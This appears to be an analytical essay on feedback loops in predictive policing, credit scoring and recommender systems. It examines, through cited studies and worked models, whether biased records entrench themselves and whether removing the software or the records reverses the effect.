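The proposed remedy leaves the software unchanged but discards some of the discovered crimes before they are entered into it. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the department drops 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B. When x is the share of patrols sent to A, a patrol adds a record from A with probability x × 0.10 × (1 − x) and one from B with probability (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 however unevenly patrols are divided. Survey statisticians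 similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

Ensign and colleagues tested this on Oakland data, using the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated daily drug use would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area. When the uncorrected urn was updated only with discovered crimes, it moved towards sending all patrols there over 1,000 simulated days. When discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, the formula gives about 60 per cent. The corrected urn settled near the right figure in both cases. PredPol's algorithm did too once they filtered its input, though its forecasts remained noisy.

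The correction requires the department to record which crimes patrols discovered and how likely each area was to get a patrol. It also gets slower as patrols become more lopsided. With an even split, the department keeps half of all finds, but at 99 to 1 it keeps only 2 per cent. If A gets no patrols, it has no finds to reweight. Real systems come close to that extreme because they rank places instead of drawing lots. The software sends no patrol to a square just below the cut-off, and the chance that an officer passes through anyway is unknown. To apply the correction, a department would have to send some patrols to places chosen at random, which is a form of exploration. The correction also assumes that finds and reports track true crime rates, which Ensign and colleagues consider generous.

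### How long old records last

Suppose a department stops the loop, and areas A and B then contribute equal numbers of new records. It still has 900 old incidents from A and 100 from B, so after n new incidents, A's share is (900 + n/2)/(1,000 + n). Each step towards an even split takes longer than the last. A's share falls to 70 per cent after 1,000 new incidents, 55 per cent after 7,000 and 51 per cent after 39,000. At ten incidents a day, reaching 55 per cent takes almost two years. This is persistence, not hysteresis.

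A's share recovers faster when the model drops old records. If 1 per cent of records drop out each day and ten new ones replace them, A's share reaches 55 per cent in about 207 days instead of 700. With a fixed time window and a steady flow of incidents, it takes seven-eighths of the window. Accounts of the window that PredPol used vary widely. Ensign and colleagues simulated the software with 180 days of data, and Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) gives a suggested period of 365 days. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites advice from PredPol to use two to five years. In Los Angeles the software analysed ten years of crime data, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*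 (2019). On the same assumptions, recovery to 55 per cent would take about five months with the shortest of these windows and eight years and nine months with the longest. PredPol gives extra weight to recent crimes, which it treats like earthquakes that can set off aftershocks, but it estimates each square's background risk from the whole window.

A short memory is an advantage only if the new records are balanced. If they all come from patrols, discarding old records speeds up the drift towards one area and can make the result permanent. Once the last record from A expires, the officer can never draw a red ball again, so no patrol goes to A and no new record from there can appear. A department that wants to discard old, biased records therefore needs data that does not depend on its patrols.

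### Do patrols raise or lower recorded crime?

The urn model assumes that patrols add to the records. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known study of this possibility, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They also assumed that patrols raised recorded crime in each targeted square by 20 per cent, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. It increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in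 the squares it had already picked.

The comparison of arrests with drug use is evidence about real records, but the feedback result is not, because Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent figure themselves and no officer followed the forecasts. PredPol also objected that it does not predict drug crime or use arrest data. Lum replied, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that their data included crime reports as well as arrests and that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent check. Lum also argued that even perfectly representative data would become unrepresentative if patrols found extra crime. This is correct, but it does not show that patrols do find extra crime.

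Patrols can also prevent crime, which reverses the feedback. Fewer burglaries in a patrolled square mean fewer records, a lower forecast and fewer patrols. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones. Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so arrests added very little to the data. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

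Jabri measured both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daytime forecasts, which changed the squares that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers received before the change with similar ones that the old forecasts would have sent them afterwards. Sending a square to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and the effects on arrests were worse for Black people than for white people.

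Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software uses. This jurisdiction's forecasts used assaults, robberies, vehicle crimes, reports of shots fired and, later, burglaries. Patrols seem to have reduced these crimes, so feedback through the crime counts would tend to correct itself. Traffic incidents were not an input, so the extra ones could not directly attract more patrols. If the department had added them to the forecasts, it could have created the kind of loop that Lum and Isaac simulated.

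The strength of a feedback loop also depends on what officers do with the forecasts. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined vehicle-location data for January 2019 and found 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol squares. More than half of the visits lasted 30 seconds or less, and many were probably officers driving past. About a third of the squares got three visits or fewer that month, and the two squares with the most recorded police time contained police buildings. An officer who crosses a square in 30 seconds is unlikely to discover much crime, so a strong loop through PredPol patrols looks implausible in Los Angeles at that time.

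### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares picked, at random, by either the algorithm or a human analyst. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used crimes reported to the police. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts', but the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

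This is useful evidence that the algorithm's maps did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It can't show that either method was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because officers could have been equally biased with either set of maps.

The trial is much less informative about entrenchment. Because the method changed from day to day, both methods drew on the same growing set of crime records. If Monday's patrols had distorted the records, the analyst who drew Tuesday's map would have used the distorted records too, and the comparison would have missed the effect. To detect a slow feedback loop, researchers would have to assign each district to one method for years and check whether patrol patterns diverged. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the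 trial did not look at where patrols concentrate after long use.

### Crimes that nobody reports

Brantingham and colleagues argue that if a loop forms around reported crime, it will at least favour places where residents ask for help. But people in some areas report crime much less often than people in others. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using a survey that asked residents whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city, 18 per cent of people within half a year, but the lowest reporting rate, 13 per cent of victims. A model similar to PredPol's, trained on reported crimes, predicted only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, it predicted 26 per cent too many.

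Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth but often picked the wrong squares, because the survey did not show which streets within a district had the unreported crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) notes that reporting rates also depend on the police, who decide whether to record a complaint, and cites research finding that police in Kensington tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents.

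This error can occur without a feedback loop, and Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate one. If two areas have equal crime but reporting rates of 13 and 28 per cent, an urn that uses only reported crimes will settle at a 31.7 per cent share for the first area, whatever its starting point. It will stay there for as long as the reporting rates differ, and removing discovered crimes from the data will not help. A feedback loop could still arise if patrols, or their absence, changed people's willingness to call the police.

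### After the software is gone

Los Angeles ended Operation LASER in 2019 and PredPol about a year later, in 2020, according to Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways*, which attributes both decisions to public outcry. Operation LASER had marked zones for extra patrols and kept lists of "chronic offenders". But the police chief said the department dropped PredPol because of its cost during the pandemic, as The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported. Santa Cruz, another Californian city, had also used PredPol, according to KQED.

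The offender lists also contained a small feedback loop. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General describes a scoring system that gave people five points for factors such as gang membership or being on parole, and one point for each "quality police contact", meaning a recorded interview in connection with a gun, in the past two years. A bulletin listed the 12 people with the most points in each area, and the programme's designers intended officers to seek them out. Being listed could therefore lead to more contacts, which added points and helped keep a person on the list. The loop was probably weak, because most of those listed had few if any contacts with the police. The department proposed to stop counting contacts, which would have removed the loop but kept the list.

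In an April 2019 memo reported by Courthouse News, the department's chief said that officers would stop using the bulletin and return to tracking people on parole or recently released from jail. The department also planned a "precision policing" approach that would combine intensive crime analysis with neighbourhood engagement. Inverse reported that these replacements largely shared the old programmes' flaws, drawing on documents studied by the campaign group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. That suggests the department kept some of the old approach, but it does not show where patrols went.

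Old records can outlast a programme in the same way. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) describes a study by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford of police departments, including those of Chicago and New Orleans, that used predictive programmes and had histories of controversial or unlawful practices. Chicago's police once kept a "heat list" of about 400 people whom a model had linked to future violence, based partly on arrest data. If a department deletes a list like that, the arrests that shaped it stay on file, as do any arrests that resulted from it.

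Replacing an algorithm with ordinary crime maps may not end the loop either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's method and two traditional hot-spot maps, one based on a month of crimes and the other on a year. All three concentrated patrols over time. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of eight settings and usually had the smallest average racial gap, but its bias grew faster than that of the year-long map, which changed most slowly by most measures. In some settings the loop favoured White neighbourhoods. The simulation drew crimes from a fixed historical list, so patrols could discover crimes but not prevent them, which probably exaggerates the feedback. The results still give reason to doubt that returning to the previous method would restore a neutral starting point.

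Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Because the crimes had no real pattern, the hot spots' locations must have been due to chance. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the hot spots formed partly because the simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions. A human analyst with equally few patrol cars would face the same limit.

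None of these studies measured whether a city's patrols spread out again after it withdrew a system. The earlier field research that Semsar and colleagues review took place in Los Angeles, Kent and Memphis and evaluated systems in use. Jabri's study comes closest, because officers stopped receiving some squares, but the department kept using PredPol and patrolled others. Measuring the effect of withdrawal would require patrol logs from before adoption, during use and after withdrawal, along with logs from similar districts that never had the software. This would be difficult in Los Angeles, where two tracking systems gave conflicting totals for PredPol patrols in the same year. They recorded 3,877 and 901 hours for one police area, and 9 and 373 for another. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol's actual forecasts but could not establish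 whether officers had spent their free time in the marked squares.

### Prediction in 2026

Police still use crime forecasting, although the programmes that made it controversial have ended. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, rates this kind of predictive policing as "Promising", partly because of evidence from a randomised trial. The rating reflects whether it achieves its intended outcomes, chiefly less crime, so a programme could earn it while slowly distorting its own records. Tools for checking those records are still limited. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas to find patterns that look unusual, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

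Newer systems may depend more heavily on what officers discover. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Almost everything found in these stops is a discovered incident, because drivers don't report what they have hidden in their own cars. If the units use the search results to choose which drivers to stop next, there will be very few outside reports to limit the feedback loop.

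## Do credit scores hold down the people they reject?

Credit offers better evidence on reversal than policing does because researchers can track whether people recover after their bad records are deleted. Laws in the United States and Sweden require credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing, to delete these records after a set time.

A credit score turns a person's credit bureau file into one number, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States. It ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next two years. A low score could hold someone down in two ways. The first is through the lender's model. The lender never learns how rejected applicants would have repaid, so a mistake about them can persist each time the model is retrained. The second is through the applicant's own circumstances. Someone who can't get a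 loan can't build a record of repaying one, and someone who pays a high interest rate is more likely to default. This could happen even if the model were perfectly accurate. The remedies also differ, because trial loans or outside data can correct a model but don't repair the finances of someone who has spent five years paying too much for credit.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

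If a lender uses its old model to fill in the missing outcomes, reject inference repeats the model's error and makes it look better supported. Suppose the lender with only 20 loans to self-employed people, four of which defaulted, adds 100 rejected applicants to its records and marks 20 of them as defaulters, as its model predicts. The estimated default rate is now 24 out of 120, which is still 20 per cent.

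The error has also become harder to undo. Thirty trial loans with three defaults would have been enough before, but now they lower the estimate only to 27 out of 150, or 18 per cent, which is still above the lender's 15 per cent cut-off. If trial loans default at the true rate of 10 per cent, the lender now needs more than 120 of them to bring the estimate below the cut-off, compared with just over 20 before.

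A better method uses outcomes that can be observed even when the lender rejects the applicant. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit files for 50 million people to check whether rejected US mortgage applicants later fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90 per cent of applicants had at least one other loan, so this method supplies most of the missing outcomes. It leaves out people who have no credit at all, about whom lenders know least.

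Their second method relied on bank inspections. Regulators periodically check whether US banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an inspection. The default rate on these extra loans estimates the risk of lending to people the bank would normally have just rejected. It was 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. Since the two rates are so close, Blattner and Nelson found no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. The inspections work like a small programme of exploration, but they provide evidence only about people near the cut-off.

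### Why a noisy score leads to more rejections

Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score was less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. When comparing an applicant who later defaulted with one who did not, the score ranked the two correctly about 81 per cent of the time among minority applicants and 86 per cent among non-minority applicants. The figures were 79 per cent for low-income applicants and 87 per cent for higher-income applicants. In a separate statistical model of lending, the typical random error in minority applicants' scores was an estimated 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores.

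Random error might seem to help as many people as it hurts, but a careful lender gives a noisy score less weight. It combines the score with the average for similar applicants:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average, where w = (1/σ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

Here σ is the typical error in the score and τ is the spread of true creditworthiness among the applicants. Suppose two groups both have an average of 600 and a spread of 50, and the lender requires an estimate of 650. In the first group σ is 25, so the weight w is 0.8, and an applicant with a score of 670 has an estimate of 656 and gets the loan. In the second group σ is 55, which is 2.2 times as large, so w is 0.45, and an applicant with the same score has an estimate of 632 and is rejected. Applicants in the second group need a score of about 711 to get the loan, compared with 663 in the first. US law forbids lenders to use race in this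 calculation, but a lender can see that a file contains little information.

A more sophisticated algorithm would not solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight did not change the accuracy gap much. About half of the gap came from the files. Minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have defaulted before and to have thin files, with few accounts or a short history. The score ranked people with one or two accounts correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for people with 10 to 14. The rest of the gap may reflect less stable incomes, which make default harder to predict from any file.

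Blattner and Nelson then used their lending model to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. Minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving people whom a fully informed lender would accept. Low-income applicants' approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify more applicants who should not get a loan. These estimates assume that lenders compete perfectly and that each group's underlying risk stays the same.

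The results suggest a loop in which a thin file leads to rejection and rejection keeps the file thin. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", but they did not follow people through such a cycle or test whether a person's file would return to normal once their access to credit did. They describe something closer to path dependence, and they showed only that the loop's first step, from thin files to extra rejections, is large.

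### Gaps that appear by 25 and last to 60

If early disadvantage compounds, score gaps should start small and grow as people age. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. In 2020 the average gap between Black and White people's scores was 95 points at age 25, 97 at age 30 and 92 at age 60. These figures compare people of different ages in the same year rather than following the same people over time. However, the gap at age 40 was 91 points in 2004 and 94 in 2020, so differences between generations are less likely to be hiding a large change with age.

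Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into five equal groups by their 2008 credit scores and followed them for twelve years. The gap between the second and fourth groups was 134 points in 2008 and 122 points in 2020. At that rate, it would take almost 90 years to halve. Most bad marks leave a US credit file after seven years, so the missed payments behind the 2008 scores had largely disappeared by 2020, and something must have kept producing new ones. The cause could have been a feedback loop or lasting differences in people's circumstances and habits.

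The evidence on how the gaps begin favours the second explanation. By age 30, 94 per cent of Black people had a credit file, compared with 91 per cent of the whole population. Black 30-year-olds had opened an average of about 10 accounts, and White 30-year-olds about 11. Minority mortgage applicants, however, were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. This seems to conflict with the similar averages, but the two studies cover different populations, and similar averages can hide a difference in the number of very thin files.

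Missed payments explained far more of the gap than early access to credit did. By age 30, 73 per cent of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 36 per cent of White people. The most common cause was an unpaid household bill, such as a phone or electricity bill, that had gone to a debt collector. Phone and electricity companies generally offer everyone the same terms, so expensive credit is unlikely to have caused many of these first bad marks.

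Income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35 per cent of the differences in missed payments between groups. Bakker and colleagues studied the effect of childhood surroundings by comparing children who moved to the same kind of place at different ages. Each extra year a child spent in a place where missed payments were 1 percentage point less common lowered that child's own rate in adulthood by 0.02 percentage points. They estimate that childhood exposure accounts for at least half of the differences between home towns. They suspect this is partly because children pick up local financial habits, but call the evidence suggestive.

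Credit may still play a part across generations. Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues found in *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit* (2024) that children whose parents had more access to credit later earned more. A parent's low score could therefore affect a child's income, even if the child's own score does little to start the gap.

The direction of the scores' errors is also evidence against the idea that they are simply too harsh. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of White people. On average, the score understated the difference in missed payments. Noise can produce this pattern without any bias in the formula. In the example above, applicants with a score of 670 had an average true creditworthiness of 656 in one group and 632 in the other. A score can therefore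 be too generous to a group on average and still, because of noise, lead lenders to reject many of its reliable members.

Accurate predictions do not rule out the second mechanism, because a low score might help cause the missed payments it predicts. To test that, researchers need to raise people's scores without changing anything else about them.

### What happens when a bad record expires

After ten years, US credit bureaus must delete the record of a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court cancels most of a person's unsecured debts. Nothing else about the person changes on that date. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used this rule to study 44,353 people with a bankruptcy on file and 20,000 without one. To isolate the effect of deletion, Musto compared how the scores of people with a bankruptcy changed in the tenth year and in other years.

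The effect was largest for people whose files were otherwise good. Those ranked just below the middle of the general population before the deletion rose 19 percentile points, and their credit card limits increased by about $1,800 that year. People near the bottom gained almost nothing because their files still contained plenty of other negative information.

The score gains did not last. Musto compared 2,888 people who lost their bankruptcy flags with people with no bankruptcy on file, allowing for differences in starting scores. By April 1996 the former bankrupts' scores were 6 points higher than expected, but 17 months later they were 8 points lower than expected. They also owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be behind on a payment. In a sample of 96 people observed monthly, the score gain disappeared within a year.

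*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) uses data on about 400,000 people and has a comparison group better suited to studying later effects. People who file for bankruptcy under Chapter 13 repay part of their debts over three to five years, and credit bureaus delete their bankruptcy flags after seven years. People who filed under Chapter 7 at the same time keep their flags for ten years, so their scores show how the Chapter 13 filers' scores would have changed without the deletion.

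Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, studied 246,000 people who had various bad marks removed from their credit reports between 2004 and 2013. They compared people before and after the removal, and accounted for changes in the economy by comparing them with people whose marks were removed in different years. Their results for bankruptcy showed no reversal.

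| Study | Compared with | Early effect on score | Later effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musto, monthly sample | People with no bankruptcy flag, allowing for starting score | +10 points at deletion | −10 points after 18 months |
| Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Bankrupts who kept their flags | +10 points in year one | +3 points in year three |
| Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney | The same people before deletion | +14 points in year one | +17 to 19 points in later years |

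The comparison groups probably explain some of the disagreement. Former bankrupts and people with the same score who have never been bankrupt may have been heading in different directions anyway, which could exaggerate Musto's reversal. The third study could err the other way. Scores tend to rise as a bankruptcy recedes, and some of that rise can look like an effect of deletion in a before-and-after comparison, although the study got similar results when it allowed for a steady trend. The second study has the most convincing comparison, and its results partly reconcile the other two. The gain reversed within two to three years among people from the places and age groups with the lowest typical scores, but it lasted among those from the places and age groups with the highest.

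A person's score can fall back to a low level even if lenders' past decisions had no effect on them, so the fall does not show that a feedback loop caused it. Suppose someone who once went bankrupt has an irregular income and misses a payment every few years. The bankruptcy flag was evidence of that risk. When the credit bureau deletes the flag, the score rises, and the next missed payment lowers it again. Some of the fall may also be automatic, because scores drop when people apply for new credit. Musto's figures on missed payments are therefore more informative than the scores. If lack of credit had been the main cause of these people's trouble, more credit should have reduced their missed payments, but missed payments increased.

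These results do not rule out a loop either. A gain of 10 points is small beside gaps of more than 90, and a system with two resting states also returns to the lower one after a small push. The deletion also had a lasting effect on access to credit that scores alone don't show. In the study by Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, credit card limits kept growing while the score gain faded, and after three years they were $1,510 higher, an increase of about half.

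### A loop that runs through employers

Some employers check credit files before hiring, which could trap people who lose a job, fall behind on bills and then can't get another job because of the unpaid bills. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested this by linking bankruptcies to the tax records of 4.7 million people. Deleting the bankruptcy flag from people's credit files had almost no effect on their employment. After three years, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points from a starting employment rate of 85 per cent. They also found no sign of a larger effect among minorities, during the weak labour market after 2008 or in states that allowed employers to check credit.

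Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, found that deleting records of missed payments earlier raised employment in Sweden by 2.8 percentage points in the year of deletion, from a base of 43 per cent. They studied 15,232 people who had at some time borrowed from a pawnbroker. Until October 2003, Swedish credit bureaus deleted these records at the end of the third calendar year after the default; from then on, they deleted each record exactly three years after the default. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore had a bad record for up to eight months longer than someone who defaulted in February 2001, while the change made no difference to people who defaulted late in the year. The study used this contrast to estimate the effect of earlier deletion. A year later, the effect on having a full-time or part-time job was smaller and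 less certain, but the effect on having any wage income persisted.

Employers' access to the records may explain much of the difference. In Sweden, employers could see the mark until the bureau deleted it, and organisations that checked these records employed about 37 per cent of the workforce. Bos and colleagues point out that American employers do not see credit scores, and that a bankruptcy stays in public court records after it leaves the credit file. A background check could therefore still find it.

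The two studies also covered different kinds of people. Most of the former bankrupts in the American study already had jobs. The Swedish sample had a much lower employment rate and included only people who had not defaulted again for almost two years. For the Swedish group, the old record probably exaggerated the current risk, so deleting it probably made estimates of that risk more accurate.

In the Swedish study, deleting the records increased access to credit in regions with high and low unemployment, but employment rose detectably only where unemployment was low. More credit alone therefore does not seem to explain the rise in employment. The pattern fits the view that employers had been using the records to reject applicants. This is the best evidence here that a bad record can itself hold someone down, and it also shows that deleting the record can help immediately.

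### Medical debt

The argument for deleting a record is stronger if the record poorly predicts how someone will behave. Unpaid medical bills are a disputed case, since an illness can leave a reliable person with a large debt. Bakker and colleagues found that 24 per cent of Black 30-year-olds had recently fallen behind on medical bills, making these the group's second most common source of serious late payments, after household bills.

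In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to remove medical debt from the credit reports that lenders use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July, before it took effect. The three main credit bureaus had already agreed to leave out paid medical debts and those under $500. Larger unpaid bills could still appear after the ruling, but they do not affect every score. VantageScore 4.0, which Bakker and colleagues used, no longer counts medical debt.

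### Lending over many rounds

Models of lending can examine effects that take longer to appear than any of these studies lasted, but their results depend on assumptions about rejected applicants. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), an influential starting point, examines how one round of lending changes borrowers' scores. In its main example, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and rejection leaves it unchanged. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

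Suppose a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan. It will then lend only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Loans to applicants with a 67 to 80 per cent chance would raise their credit scores on average, but the lender has no reason to offer those loans. A rule that made it approve more of these applicants would help them. But if the rule also forced it to lend to people with less than a 67 per cent chance, their scores would fall on average, so a policy meant to help a disadvantaged group could leave that group worse off.

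The long-run effect of a rejection depends heavily on how long it lasts. In a simple invented model, everyone has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting in any year with a loan, and the lender rejects anyone with a default on file. If records never expire, only 35 per cent of people can still borrow after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty, and eventually nobody can. If records expire after seven years, people borrow for ten years on average and then wait seven, so in the long run 10 out of 17, or 59 per cent, can borrow at any time. With expiry after three years, the share is 77 per cent. Exclusion is permanent in this model only if records are. When records expire, the share who can borrow settles at a level set by the expiry period, wherever it starts, so returning to an earlier expiry period restores the earlier share.

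True hysteresis is possible if expensive credit itself causes default. Suppose 5 per cent of borrowers default at interest rates up to 15 per cent, and 25 per cent default at higher rates. The lender loses the whole loan in a default and pays 5 per cent interest on the money it lends. To break even, it must charge 10.5 per cent if 5 per cent of borrowers default (1.05/0.95 ≈ 1.105), and 40 per cent if 25 per cent default (1.05/0.75 = 1.40). Both rates are resting states, and the lender's forecast of defaults is correct at both.

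If the lender's own borrowing cost rises to 10 per cent, its break-even rate rises to 15.8 per cent. At that rate, defaults rise to 25 per cent, which pushes the break-even rate up to 47 per cent. When the borrowing cost returns to 5 per cent, the rate falls only to 40 per cent. Even if the lender could borrow at zero interest, the rate would fall only to 33 per cent, still too high to reduce defaults. A lender that cut its rate to 20 per cent would get back 90 cents for each dollar lent and might conclude that it could never lend to these borrowers profitably. At 14 per cent, defaults would fall to 5 per cent and the lender would make a profit, but its recent records would contain no loans at that rate.

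The studies of real borrowers can't show whether loan markets contain traps like this one. Blattner and Nelson deliberately left interest rates out of their lending model, and the credit files that Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used did not record them.

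## Does switching off a recommender undo what it did?

A recommender is a model that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Platforms can often switch it off for individual users, so researchers can randomly assign people to have it or go without. In a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, turning the recommender on shifted people's political attitudes, while turning it off for people who already used it had no detectable effect. This looks like hysteresis, but no participant went through both changes, and a study of YouTube suggests that some of a recommender's effects disappear after a few hours of viewing.

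### How recommendations narrow

Users can click only on what a platform shows them, and the platform uses their clicks to decide what to show next. Suppose a video app divides its recommendations between cooking and football in proportion to a user's past clicks. If the user is equally likely to click on either, the app works like the urn in the policing model, and chance differences in early clicks permanently skew the mix.

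Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examined a stronger loop, in which seeing an item also changes how much the user likes it. They gave each item an interest score, which is positive if the user likes it and negative if not, and which has no upper or lower limit. In the simplest version, each showing changes the score by a fixed rule:

next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b.

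If k is between −2 and 0, the score settles at −b/k wherever it started, much as the viewing times in the earlier example approached 20 minutes. If k is above 0, a score that starts above −b/k keeps rising, and one that starts below it keeps falling. For example, with k = 0.1 and b = −0.2, −b/k is 2. A score of 3 rises to 3.1, 3.21 and 3.33, while a score of 1 falls to 0.9, 0.79 and 0.67 and eventually becomes a dislike that keeps getting stronger. If k is below −2, the score swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

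Real reactions involve chance, so Jiang and colleagues also proved a result for random changes. If the platform keeps showing an item, three conditions together guarantee that the user's interest score for it will rise or fall without limit and not keep returning to normal. A high score must always have some chance of rising, and a low score some chance of falling. No single showing can change the score by more than a fixed amount. Once the score is extreme enough, each showing must push it further out, on average, by at least some fixed amount. The first condition alone guarantees only that the score will at some time pass any given level, and it could still spend almost all its time near normal.

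Under these conditions, even random recommendations eventually push a user's interests to extremes, and the choice of recommender affects only the speed. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user who saw five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. For about half of the items, a click raised the user's interest and an ignored recommendation lowered it. For the rest, a click lowered interest and an ignored recommendation raised it, so interest tended to correct itself. A recommender given the user's exact current interests narrowed them faster than two standard learning methods, and random choice was slowest. Under every method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon shrank to five items.

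Exploration, which corrected the lender's mistake about self-employed borrowers, was less reliable here. Adding some randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the narrowing, because it helped find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the narrowing. Steadily adding new items worked better, because the platform can then stop showing each item before the user's interest in it becomes extreme. This stopped the narrowing for both learning methods, but not for the perfectly informed recommender, which kept showing the same older items.

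None of this shows whether the narrowing would reverse. In the simulation, the user's interest in an item changes only when the platform shows it, so switching the recommender off would freeze every interest at its current level. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, assume instead that people who stop clicking drift back towards their original opinion. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion (0.3), their latest opinion (0.3) and the recommended content (0.4). Someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 will settle at about 0.14. If they then stop clicking, half of the remaining shift disappears at each step, and after five steps they are back at −0.96. Whether the effect lasts in these models depends on what the researchers assumed, and only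 evidence from real users can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Individuals and the whole audience

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. If a thousand shoppers buy the same unfamiliar brand of coffee on its recommendation, each has tried something new, but sales have become more concentrated. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

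Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 real shoppers and 366 listeners. Each simulated person made a fixed share of their choices, called the adoption rate, from a list of 20 recommendations and the rest on their own. The team tested eight kinds of recommender, retrained them every month and measured how unevenly people spread their choices.

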